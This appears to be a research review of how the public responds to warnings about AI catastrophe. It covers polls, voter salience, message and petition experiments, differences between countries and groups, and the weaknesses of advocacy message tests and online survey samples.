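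In September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked Americans about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought these leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll doesn't show whether this suspicion made the 26% less worried about AI. Some may already have been sceptical of AI risk, and others may have believed in the danger but doubted the motives of the people describing it.

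GovAI's 2018 experiment partly tested whether the speaker affects how people respond to a warning. An article quoting Elon Musk, a technology executive, lowered support for military AI, while a similar article quoting Stephen Hawking had no detectable effect. If people distrusted executives, we would expect the opposite. However, the estimates were too imprecise to show which article had the larger effect, and Musk's reputation has changed since.

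The evidence on investors consists of interviews, which don't show that a warning changed what anyone would pay for a share. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that analysts were focused on revenue while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Axios suggests that extinction risk might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors worry instead that such talk could lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares.

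A proper test would show people the same warning, attributed either to an AI company's chief executive or to a scientist with no stake in the industry, and include a control group that reads no warning. Researchers would then ask participants how capable they think AI products are, whether they would buy or invest in them, and whether they support safety rules. The test would need about 1,570 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two speakers' effects. If the executive's warning raised interest in the product but not support for rules, the critics would have a strong case.

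### Belief in the danger in autumn 2026

After more than three years of prominent warnings, most Americans take the danger seriously. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Evidently, many people see AI as both dangerous and useful. This is compatible with the hype hypothesis, but people could easily have learned from using chatbots that they are useful.

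In a poll for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, Public First asked 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Seventy percent of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Forty-eight percent of adults favored a pause in development, while 31% preferred to continue.

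Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counts everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as afraid, which the answers don't establish. Someone might call a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. For the same reason, the two polls don't show that belief in the danger rose from 53% to 63% in a year.

These results are evidence against the idea that most people reject extinction warnings out of hand, but they don't rule out backfire. If 70% would have seen at least a moderate risk without the warnings, then the warnings backfired by lowering that share to 63%. Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon resigned, and asking the same question a week earlier would have given some idea of how people reacted to that news.

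Seismic and its partners could also reply that believing in a danger is different from engaging with it. They had already reported in their paper that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and complained that so few of them had done anything about it.

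## From concern to political action

Warnings about AI can make people more worried and more favorable to regulation, but there is little evidence that they make people do anything about it. In one large experiment, a pessimistic speech about AI and jobs raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not detectably raise willingness to sign a petition. Across the whole experiment, only about one in 15 of those who said they would sign did so. Few American voters rank AI among their top issues, although most want it regulated.

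### Four outcomes

A message about AI can affect four outcomes, and most experiments measure only the first two:

- Concern is how likely or harmful people think AI's dangers are, and how much they worry about them.
- Policy support is whether people favor a particular law when someone asks.
- Salience is how important people think AI is compared with other issues.
- Action is what people do, such as signing a petition, calling a representative or choosing a candidate because of AI.

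Supporting a law in a survey takes almost no effort, and a person can support any number of laws. Salience is harder to change because AI can rise in someone's ranking of issues only if another issue falls. Political action takes time and sometimes requires people to give their names.

A message can therefore succeed on one outcome and fail on the next. A reader who becomes frightened of AI may doubt that any government can control it. Another may support mandatory safety tests but vote based on grocery prices. Someone who considers AI the most important issue may never see a petition, or may think one signature makes no difference. People also skip steps, for example by signing a petition only because a friend asked them to.

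### From worry to policy support

Many people believe that AI is dangerous but don't worry much about it. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults for the second wave of Pulse, its repeated survey of public attitudes. Asked how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society, 19% answered "not at all", 37% "only a little bit" and 29% "a fair amount", which leaves about 15% who worried more. Yet among the half of participants who rated statements about AI from −3 to +3, agreement that it poses a significant danger averaged 1.2.

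Worry about AI had grown since 2023, though the growth seemed to be slowing. A randomly chosen participant had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. The chance of being more worried than a participant from the first wave, in mid-2024, was 51%. Pulse asked about worry over AI on its own, so these results don't show whether people worry more about AI than about other issues.

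People who see more risk in AI are much more likely to want restrictions. In their 2023 survey, Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk with four statements, one about human extinction and one each about harm to the participant, to people in the United States and to future generations. The average answer correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and at 0.64 with support for banning advanced AI. Trust and demographics explained 28% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 20% of the variation in support for a ban. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

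These correlations don't show that raising people's concern would raise their support. Someone who already wants a ban may describe AI as risky to justify it. A general dislike of new technology could produce both attitudes. The correlations could also be inflated because all the risk and policy statements used the same seven-point agreement scale, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation and that asking everything in one survey may have biased the results.

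Even if the whole association were causal, a typical warning would change support only slightly. Suppose a message raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of Hoes and Gilardi's clearest effect. After accounting for other attitudes, support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk, and one standard deviation of support was 1.56 points. The expected increase is

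$$0.2 \times 0.49 \times 1.56 \approx 0.15 \text{ points}$$

on a seven-point scale. Randomized experiments such as Johanna's are better evidence that warnings can raise support. But even they don't prove that extra concern caused the extra support, because a text can affect each separately.

### How important AI is to voters

The share of Americans who call AI an important issue depends mostly on how many issues they can choose. For its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll that recorded the top two issues of 3,008 registered voters. An October AP-NORC survey, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health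 Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), evidently let people name many issues, since 85% named the economy and 84% the cost of living.

| Poll in 2026 | What people named | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April to September | Most important problem, in their own words | 1% or less each month (for technology in general) |
| Puck, July | Biggest issue | 2% |
| Puck, July | Biggest or second-biggest issue | 4% |
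| The Argument, May–June | Top two issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October | All the most important issues in their vote | 35% |

Campaigners could quote the 35% as evidence that AI matters to voters, and their opponents could quote the 1% against them. The lower figures are a better guide to which issue would decide a voter's choice between candidates who differed on several. In Pew Research Center (2026)'s July survey, fewer than 4% of registered voters most wanted to hear their congressional candidates discuss AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

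AI was the fastest-rising issue in Blue Rose Research's polling, which is some sign of growth. But in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 3% named AI as one of the two biggest issues, so the rise to 4% in July could easily be chance variation.

The poll by The Argument shows a gap between concern and salience. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters polled) left AI out of their top two issues. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because AI could have been third on their list. They may also expect the danger to be decades away, or think politicians can do nothing about it.

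Far more people support AI safety policies than consider AI a top issue. In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. A politician who ignores AI may therefore disagree with most voters and still lose few votes. Congressional staff seem to know this. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' April survey of senior staffers, only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms.

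Data centers may bring AI into elections more directly. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed building data centers in their own community. However, a voter can oppose a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no view on AI safety.

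### A speech about AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues ran the experiment that followed people as far as a petition. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults, roughly a third each in the United States, Germany and Italy. The control group read nothing, and the other participants read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI.
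- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and made both promises.

Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. Later they could choose to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches, or none. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% said they would sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed those shares, in percentage points.

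| Speech | Wants policymakers to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The balanced speech made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign, which is the clearest evidence that support and action can change separately. The pessimistic speech may have mobilized a few people or none, since the 95% interval for its effect on willingness to sign runs from about −1.7 to +3.3 points.

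When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found a difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With roughly 750 people per group, they could have missed a difference of a few points. The US presidential election and the collapse of the German government also took place between the two surveys.

### Whether politicizing AI reduces mobilization

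Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to mobilize, and suggest that this helps explain why politicians avoid the subject. Their results support that conclusion for the optimistic and balanced speeches but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say.

Part of the decline looks like ordinary persuasion. The optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, and people who have just heard that AI will create jobs have less reason to demand protection from it. The balanced speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the optimistic petition, by 3.4 points. All three speeches also ended with a politician promising to act, which may have made a petition seem less necessary. The experiment didn't include a speech accusing the government of doing nothing, which might have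 had a different effect.

The comparison with the control group is also less reliable than it appears. People who read a speech couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about it, and some gave up, while the control group had no such questions. The control group had 3,304 people at the end, against about 2,700 in each of the other groups, so if the groups started at the same size, nearly one in five speech readers dropped out. The results held when Battiston and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education, income and other traits, but they couldn't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a tendency to agree to whatever a survey proposes.

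One of their own checks suggests that this matters. They repeated the analysis after removing readers who had made several mistakes on the questions, a step that could remove nobody from the control group. The estimated effects on willingness to sign then became more negative for every speech:

| Speech | All readers | Readers who made few mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −3.0 | −6.4 |
| Balanced | −3.5 | −6.5 |
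| Pessimistic | +0.8 | −1.6 |

Battiston and colleagues take the larger effects as a sign that the main results may understate the power of political messages. But the analysis removed careless readers only from the groups that read a speech, which would also lower the estimates if those readers readily promised to sign. The same problem could account for part of the original three-point decline.

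Comparing the speeches avoids this problem, because readers of every speech had to answer questions. Willingness to sign was about four points higher after the pessimistic speech than after either of the others, and about five points higher among readers who made few mistakes. A politician who has decided to talk about AI and jobs would therefore mobilize more people with the pessimistic speech. It is still unclear whether that speech would mobilize more people than saying nothing.

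The averages may hide differences between audiences. The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65, but Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen such groups. Even if no group had responded, chance would produce a result this strong in at least one group about one time in nine.

### From 43% to 3%

Across all four groups, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, signed one on Change.org. The design probably widened this gap. Battiston and colleagues wanted to offer the link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company didn't allow it, so the link appeared on the final screen after more questions. By then, some people may have just wanted to finish. Signing also meant going to another website and supporting the petition publicly. Still, political action outside a survey usually takes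 at least as much effort as clicking a link.

The researchers couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the speech each signer had read, so we don't know which speech produced the most signatures. The table of effects therefore covers only what people said they would do. Matching the signatures would have helped only if the effects were large. At an actual signing rate of about 3%, detecting a rise to 4% takes about 5,300 people per group, roughly twice as many as read each speech. The experiment could have detected a rise to about 4.5%.

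Stated intentions poorly predicted which petition would get the most signatures. When asked, 17% of the control group chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Among the people who went on to sign, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. These signers came from all four groups, but the speeches didn't change the choice of petition enough to explain the balanced petition's lead.

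Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the whole population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That is a poor forecast for a real petition because most people would never see it. Their participants were taking a paid survey that asked them to think about AI for several minutes and then gave them a link.

In the follow-up, about half of participants said they had become politically active on AI or would become so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Such talk could matter, but it is a much weaker commitment than a signature. Seismic's ranking of messages and Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment didn't directly measure any action either.

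### Whether the result would hold in 2026

Battiston and colleagues surveyed people when politicians rarely talked about AI. They found that AI barely featured in the Facebook posts of party leaders or in the election programs of the main parties in the three countries. No one appears to have repeated the experiment since, and public opinion has changed in ways that could alter the result.

The decline in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand on how AI would affect jobs, about 29% of the sample. If more people have an opinion now, an optimistic or balanced speech may deter fewer people from signing. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI also rose from 19% in late 2024, around the time of the experiment, to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers. Angry people may be harder to reassure and more willing to sign.

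Pessimism about jobs has probably changed less, at least in the United States. In the control group, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in March 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll found that seven in ten Americans did. A pessimistic speech would still tell most listeners something they already believe.

Party loyalty could matter more than any of this. The fictitious politician had no party, but real politicians do, and voters may reject a warning about AI because of the speaker's party. Opinion on AI had not split far along party lines by July 2026, when 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. If the parties take opposing positions, the same speech could mobilize one party's voters and put off the other's.

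A crisis could raise the salience of AI faster than speeches could. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. Low salience today is therefore weak evidence of how voters would react if AI caused mass unemployment or a serious accident.

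## Differences between countries and groups of people

People in some countries and groups worry much more about AI than people in others, but it is rarely clear whether warnings also change their minds more. The few experiments that cover several countries mostly tested arguments about jobs or regulation, not catastrophe. Many claims that an audience is "receptive" are based on what its members already believed, or on comparisons between a few dozen people.

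### Starting concern and response to a message

Suppose researchers run the same experiment in two groups, and these shares of people say they worry about an AI catastrophe:

| | Control group | Read a warning | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 77% | +2 points |
| Group B | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

Group A was more worried with or without the warning, but the warning had five times the effect in group B. A poll would show only the difference in worry. Someone recruiting volunteers might prefer group A, where more people already agree, but advertisements meant to change opinion would do better in group B.

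The figures could also run the other way, because people who already worry may find a warning easier to believe.

### The Seismic survey in five countries

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Across the five countries, 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. The foundation's summary gives few contrasts between countries. In one, 50% of Americans but 37% of French people said a partner's romantic or deep emotional relationship with an AI would be infidelity, a difference that may reflect attitudes to infidelity as much as to AI.

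Survey participants ranked AI low among the world's problems, but that may be changing. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show how much concern grew.

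Seismic also looked for audiences that campaigners could mobilize. Participants placed themselves on 15 sliders, each running between two opposite statements. As *From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains, the analysts merged overlapping questions into a smaller number of dimensions, then used a clustering method to sort people with similar positions into 20 segments. They picked out five whose members were more concerned about some aspect of AI, or saw their jobs as more exposed to it, and were also more likely to take civic action. The paper describes two of the five in detail:

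- Tech-Positive Urbanites, equivalent to about 20 million people in the five countries, are educated, politically active and heavy users of AI. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
- World Guardians, about 31 million people, are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

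The paper describes both groups as particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms. However, the analysts selected the groups for their existing worries and habits, and the later ranking of 18 messages used a separate American sample. Because the World Guardians are already convinced, they might be easy to mobilize, but a message might change few of their opinions.

### Experiments in more than one country

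Messages about AI have had similar effects in different Western countries. Battiston and colleagues found this in the United States, Germany and Italy for speeches about jobs, and Kuo and Gallego found it in five European countries for objections to regulation. Hoes and Gilardi included Britons in only one of their three studies of extinction headlines, so there is little basis for comparing Britons with Americans.

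An experiment in the United States and Japan shows that people with the same initial beliefs can react differently. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in the two countries. At the start, workers in both countries typically expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year and 20% within five years, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, a job-search company's research arm that took part in the study. The researchers then told one random group that a well-known study expected generative AI to replace 14% of current jobs, and told another group that the figure was 47%.

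In both countries, people moved their forecasts toward the figure they had read. In Japan, a higher forecast also strengthened their intention to use generative AI at work. Each extra point in the one-year forecast raised that intention by 4.9 points. But the one-year forecast moved by only about 0.03 points for every point of distance from the expert figure. The 33-point gap between the two messages therefore changed the forecast by about one point and the intention by about five.

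American workers showed no such increase. Instead, they expected weaker short-term demand for labor and less need for the skills their jobs require, and graduates reacted most strongly. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that Japanese workers had more catching up to do, since 31% of them used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans. This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the experiment didn't vary how much people used AI. The experiment also tested a claim about jobs, and people may not respond to a forecast of catastrophe by learning to use the technology.

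Averages for a whole country can hide opposite reactions. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on jobs, people became less concerned. The information also shifted which policies they wanted, but in opposite directions depending on what they had expected beforehand. If a message raises support for a policy by five points in half the population and lowers it by five in the other half, the average effect is zero, and researchers who look only at the average will miss both changes.

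The seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found differences between countries, although it tested features of policies rather than messages. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. But when people chose between specific proposals, the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weakest in China and India, and it was not statistically significant in China (P = 0.072). Chinese respondents who want AI regulated may therefore have economic growth in mind as much as danger, and a campaigner who saw only their general support for regulation could easily mistake it for a preference for safety.

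### China, India, Latin America and Africa

People in poorer countries tend to see AI more favorably. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought so and 37% thought the opposite. More people in emerging economies would be left to persuade with a warning, but they might also be less willing to believe it.

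Very few studies have tested whether AI catastrophe arguments persuade people differently across countries or groups. Gallego and Kuo's six-country experiment on arguments about regulation included China, India and Japan, but it didn't test warnings of catastrophe. There appear to be no published randomized tests of AI catastrophe warnings from India, South Korea, Latin America or Africa, though studies in languages other than English are easy to miss.

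Chinese researchers have run some experiments on related questions. *The Information Framing Effect of "AI Unemployment"* (2024) reports a series of experiments comparing two numerical ways of presenting job losses from AI. People who saw the figures as probabilities were more willing to recommend jobs that involve frequent interaction with AI. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers an April 2026 experiment on 635 Chinese adults. It tested whether their reactions to information about AI depended on how visible the risks were and which of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, provided the information. This is close to a test of whether people believe a company's warning less than a scientist's, but each of the 12 combinations of risk visibility and source had only about 53 people. The published record contains the data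 but no results.

*Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, a larger Japanese experiment that also concerns jobs, was due to begin in the second half of 2026 on a panel with about 10,000 respondents per survey.

Most of the other evidence comes from surveys. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) finds that fear of job loss across Latin America peaked in 2018, probably in part because the question's wording had changed. Brazilians and South Africans were both in the seven-country experiment on regulation, and the Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. An American message that relies on distrust of those firms may therefore work less well in Brazil, but nobody appears to have tried one there.

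### Six British mindsets

The most detailed study of how different audiences respond to messages is *The UK AI Compass* (Daniel Stone, 2026), a British survey published in June by the research organization Diffusion. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025, and the effective sample size after weighting was 2,774.

Diffusion sorted people into six "mindsets" by their attitudes to AI, such as how concerned and excited they were, whether they trusted the government to control it, and who they thought would benefit. Everyone then took a dial test of five policy messages in random order, using a 0-to-100 slider, and afterwards gave each message a considered rating.

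A message about making AI companies pay for the creative work they use had the highest considered rating, at 75. The "Alarmed Populists", a fifth of the public, almost all of whom are concerned about AI, rated it 84. A message about innovation and growth divided the audiences most. The Alarmed Populists rated it 61, while the "Market Optimists", the group most excited about AI, rated it 75.

With no control group, these ratings show only which messages each audience likes. The differences between mindsets also come partly from how analysts defined the groups. If they group people by how much they fear AI and distrust the industry's influence, the most distrustful group will probably prefer a message that attacks companies.

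The message closest to a catastrophe warning called for keeping AI under human control to prevent "runaway risks". It had the lowest slider scores of the five messages, ending at 66, and Stone concludes that the argument fails to engage people who don't follow AI closely. But the low scores could equally mean that listeners disliked the prospect of runaway AI. Stone interprets a drop during the message about protecting workers in a similar way. Scores in two groups fell below the neutral 50 as the speaker described corporations replacing British workers, which Stone reads as disapproval of the corporations and a sign that the message was working. Alarmed Populists gave the runaway-risk message 77 on reflection, well above their rating for innovation.

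### Age, sex, education, politics and familiarity

The next table separates people's existing views from their responses to the arguments. The British figures come from Diffusion, and the figures on ideology come from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

| Trait | Difference in starting attitudes | Difference in response |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 78% of Britons aged 55 and over are concerned about AI's future, against 63% of those aged 18–24 | A pessimistic speech about jobs made over-65s more willing to sign a petition, but they were one of a dozen groups examined |
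| Sex | British women are 10 points more likely than men to be concerned | No clear result |
| Education | 72% of Britons without a degree are concerned, against 63% of graduates | US graduates reacted more strongly to forecasts of job loss |
| Left–right ideology | No detectable difference in support for regulation in seven countries | No detectable difference in how much people preferred safety in a proposal |
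| Familiarity | 31% of Britons who have used AI are excited about its future, against 11% of those who haven't | Newcomers to the arguments moved most at the Harvard talk, which had no control group |

Some differences in starting attitudes sound larger than they are. Seismic announced that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men", but didn't say how it measured this. If the figure compares the shares of women and men who are concerned, the gap would be far wider than in Diffusion's survey.

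The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that AI is not a polarized issue in the United States, though the parties differ somewhat. Democrats and Republicans who start from similar views could still respond differently to the same message. In the American ranking of 18 messages, those about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which suggests that preferences may differ by party. But no published experiment appears to have established that a warning about AI catastrophe affects one party's voters more than the other's.

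The claims conflict most about familiarity with AI. Stone argues that knowing about AI may make people more worried, and points out that just over 80% of people in each of three mindsets use AI, while the share who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81%. But the mindsets were defined partly by concern, so they were bound to differ on it. Across the whole sample, people who had used AI were more excited about it. That could be because enthusiasts try it first, but when Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned people to use generative AI, those people also came to view it more favorably. Using a chatbot and hearing the case for catastrophe are different kinds of familiarity, and they may have opposite effects on concern.

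### Why claims about subgroups are fragile

To show that a message works better in one group than in another, researchers have to estimate two effects and subtract one from the other. Each estimate comes from only part of the sample, and the errors of both add to the uncertainty. If one group makes up a share $p$ of the sample and everyone else makes up the rest, the number of people needed grows by a factor of

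$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

compared with detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample. The factor is 4 for two equal halves and about 18 for a group that makes up 6% of the sample. The table applies it to a yes-or-no question that 60% of the control group answer with yes, with the usual 80% power.

| What researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A five-point effect in the whole sample | 2,900 |
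| A five-point difference between the effects in two equal halves | 11,800 |
| A 2.5-point difference between the effects in two equal halves | 47,000 |
| A five-point difference between the effect in a 6% group and the effect in everyone else | 52,000 |

Almost no study of AI messages is large enough for the second row. Researchers often don't subtract one group's effect from the other's. They find a statistically significant effect in one group and none in another, and conclude that the groups differ. Suppose the effect is 6 points in one group and 4 in the other, each with a margin of error of 5 points. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a margin of error of 7. The difference between Japanese and American workers needs the same check.

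In Diffusion's survey, a random third of participants rated how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. For another third, the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and for the rest, "before China does". Overall, 53% called it extremely or very important when the question mentioned neither country, 63% when it mentioned the United States and 55% when it mentioned China. The table shows the effect of mentioning China among supporters of the Green Party and of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The group sizes and margins of error are estimates based on the parties' shares of the sample and the extra uncertainty from weighting.

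| Group | Plain version | China version | Effect | People per version | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted Green in 2024 | 39% | 31% | −8 | 55 | ±26 |
| Would vote Green now | 37% | 34% | −3 | 150 | ±16 |
| Voted Reform in 2024 | 50% | 70% | +20 | 120 | ±18 |
| Would vote Reform now | 53% | 69% | +16 | 210 | ±13 |

The results for Green voters don't support Stone's conclusion that mentioning the wrong competitor to the wrong audience "backfires". An eight-point drop among 55 people per version is well within what chance could produce, and the drop shrinks to three points in the larger group of current supporters. The rise among Reform supporters is more credible, but the 19-point difference between the two parties' current supporters has a margin of error of about 21 points, so it too could be due to chance. The wording also changed what people were judging, because someone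 may care about independence from America without caring whether Britain beats China.

Searching many groups makes chance findings likely. Diffusion reports the effect of each added phrase in six mindsets, four groups of past voters and four groups of current supporters, or 28 comparisons in all. If neither phrase had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual threshold would still be about 76%. The groups overlap, so the exact figure would differ, but chance findings would still be a problem.

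Researchers can reduce these risks by naming one or two comparisons before they collect data and recruiting enough people from each group, instead of relying on however many turn up in a national sample. If Reform and Green supporters really differ by about 20 points, roughly 370 of each would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would need about 5,900 of each to detect a five-point difference.

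## How far to trust tests run by advocates and pollsters

Some advocates and pollsters run sound experiments on AI messages, but some of their most striking figures come from weak designs. Readers can often recognize a weak design from the published questions and methods. A test can go wrong in the choice of messages, the sample, the control condition, the outcome question, the analysis or the publication. Academics make the same mistakes, but a sponsor with a cause has an extra reason to publicize a large number.

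### Messages that differ in more than the argument

Messages are confounded when they differ in something besides the argument, such as length, vividness or source. If a long story about losing control of AI persuades more people than a two-sentence statistic about misuse, they may have been responding to the story format rather than the argument. This error can favor either argument, but it probably tends to favor the one the sponsor believes in, since people usually write better about what convinces them.

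*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which Noah Wilson, who campaigns for more public outreach on AI risk, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts. Those who read a summary of expert opinion spent an average of 1 minute 37 seconds on the whole survey, compared with 4 minutes 11 seconds for those who read a hypothetical story about gradually losing control of AI. The story scored highest, but the differences between the four texts could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.18 for concern). Even a clear lead for the story would not have shown whether readers responded to the argument, the narrative or the extra length.

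Matching the texts for length and tone helps, but readers may still make different assumptions about things the texts don't mention. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out that information about one feature of a scenario changes what people assume about others. For example, someone who reads that an imaginary country is a democracy may guess where it is. Likewise, readers may assume that a terrorist with a chatbot could strike next year and that a hostile superintelligence is decades away, even if neither text mentions a date.

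Researchers can reduce confounding by writing several texts for each argument and randomly assigning people among them. Suppose that the effects of different texts for one argument vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, that researchers use $k$ texts per argument, and that $n$ people read about each argument. If individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between two arguments is

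$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If 3,000 people read each argument, 60% answer yes to the survey question, and the effects of different texts making the same argument have a standard deviation of two percentage points, then testing one text per argument gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference between two arguments. Doubling the number of people lowers it only to 3.0, while using eight texts per argument with the original number of people lowers it to 1.6. AI Impacts used one text per argument, and Seismic and its partners used three per theme.

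A reader can spot confounding by comparing the messages side by side, which is possible only if the sponsor publishes them in full.

### Who answers online surveys

Many message tests use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for money or other rewards. Some members rush through without reading, and others lie about who they are to qualify for more surveys. According to Pew Research Center (2026), these bogus respondents are mainly a problem in opt-in polls, and panels recruited offline by random sampling generally avoid them. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, so results for those groups deserve extra caution.

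In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested attention checks, an automated screening service and matching to voter records in a survey of 11,114 adults. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method reliably solved the problem.

Bogus or inattentive respondents can push a result up or down, depending on what the researchers report. The survey firm SSRS describes an extreme "positivity bias" among bogus respondents, which would inflate the share of people who say they support a law. Measured treatment effects usually shrink instead, because people who don't read a message can't respond to it. If one person in five ignores the text, a true effect of five points shows up as four, and the study needs about 56% more people to detect it.

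AI agents that answer online surveys are another source of bad data. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the same AI-detection tests on respondents from seven platforms and on people they surveyed in person. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, which Hoes and Gilardi and many others have used, and 41% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

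People who paste in text from a chatbot can fail these tests too, so the figures don't measure how many respondents were fully automated. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, puts automated agents at 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 11% to 16%. It found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than the agents did. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026) also argue that the alarm is overstated, partly because researchers have confused people who get help from AI with agents that take surveys alone. One of the five works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

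Written answers are probably the most vulnerable to AI use. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

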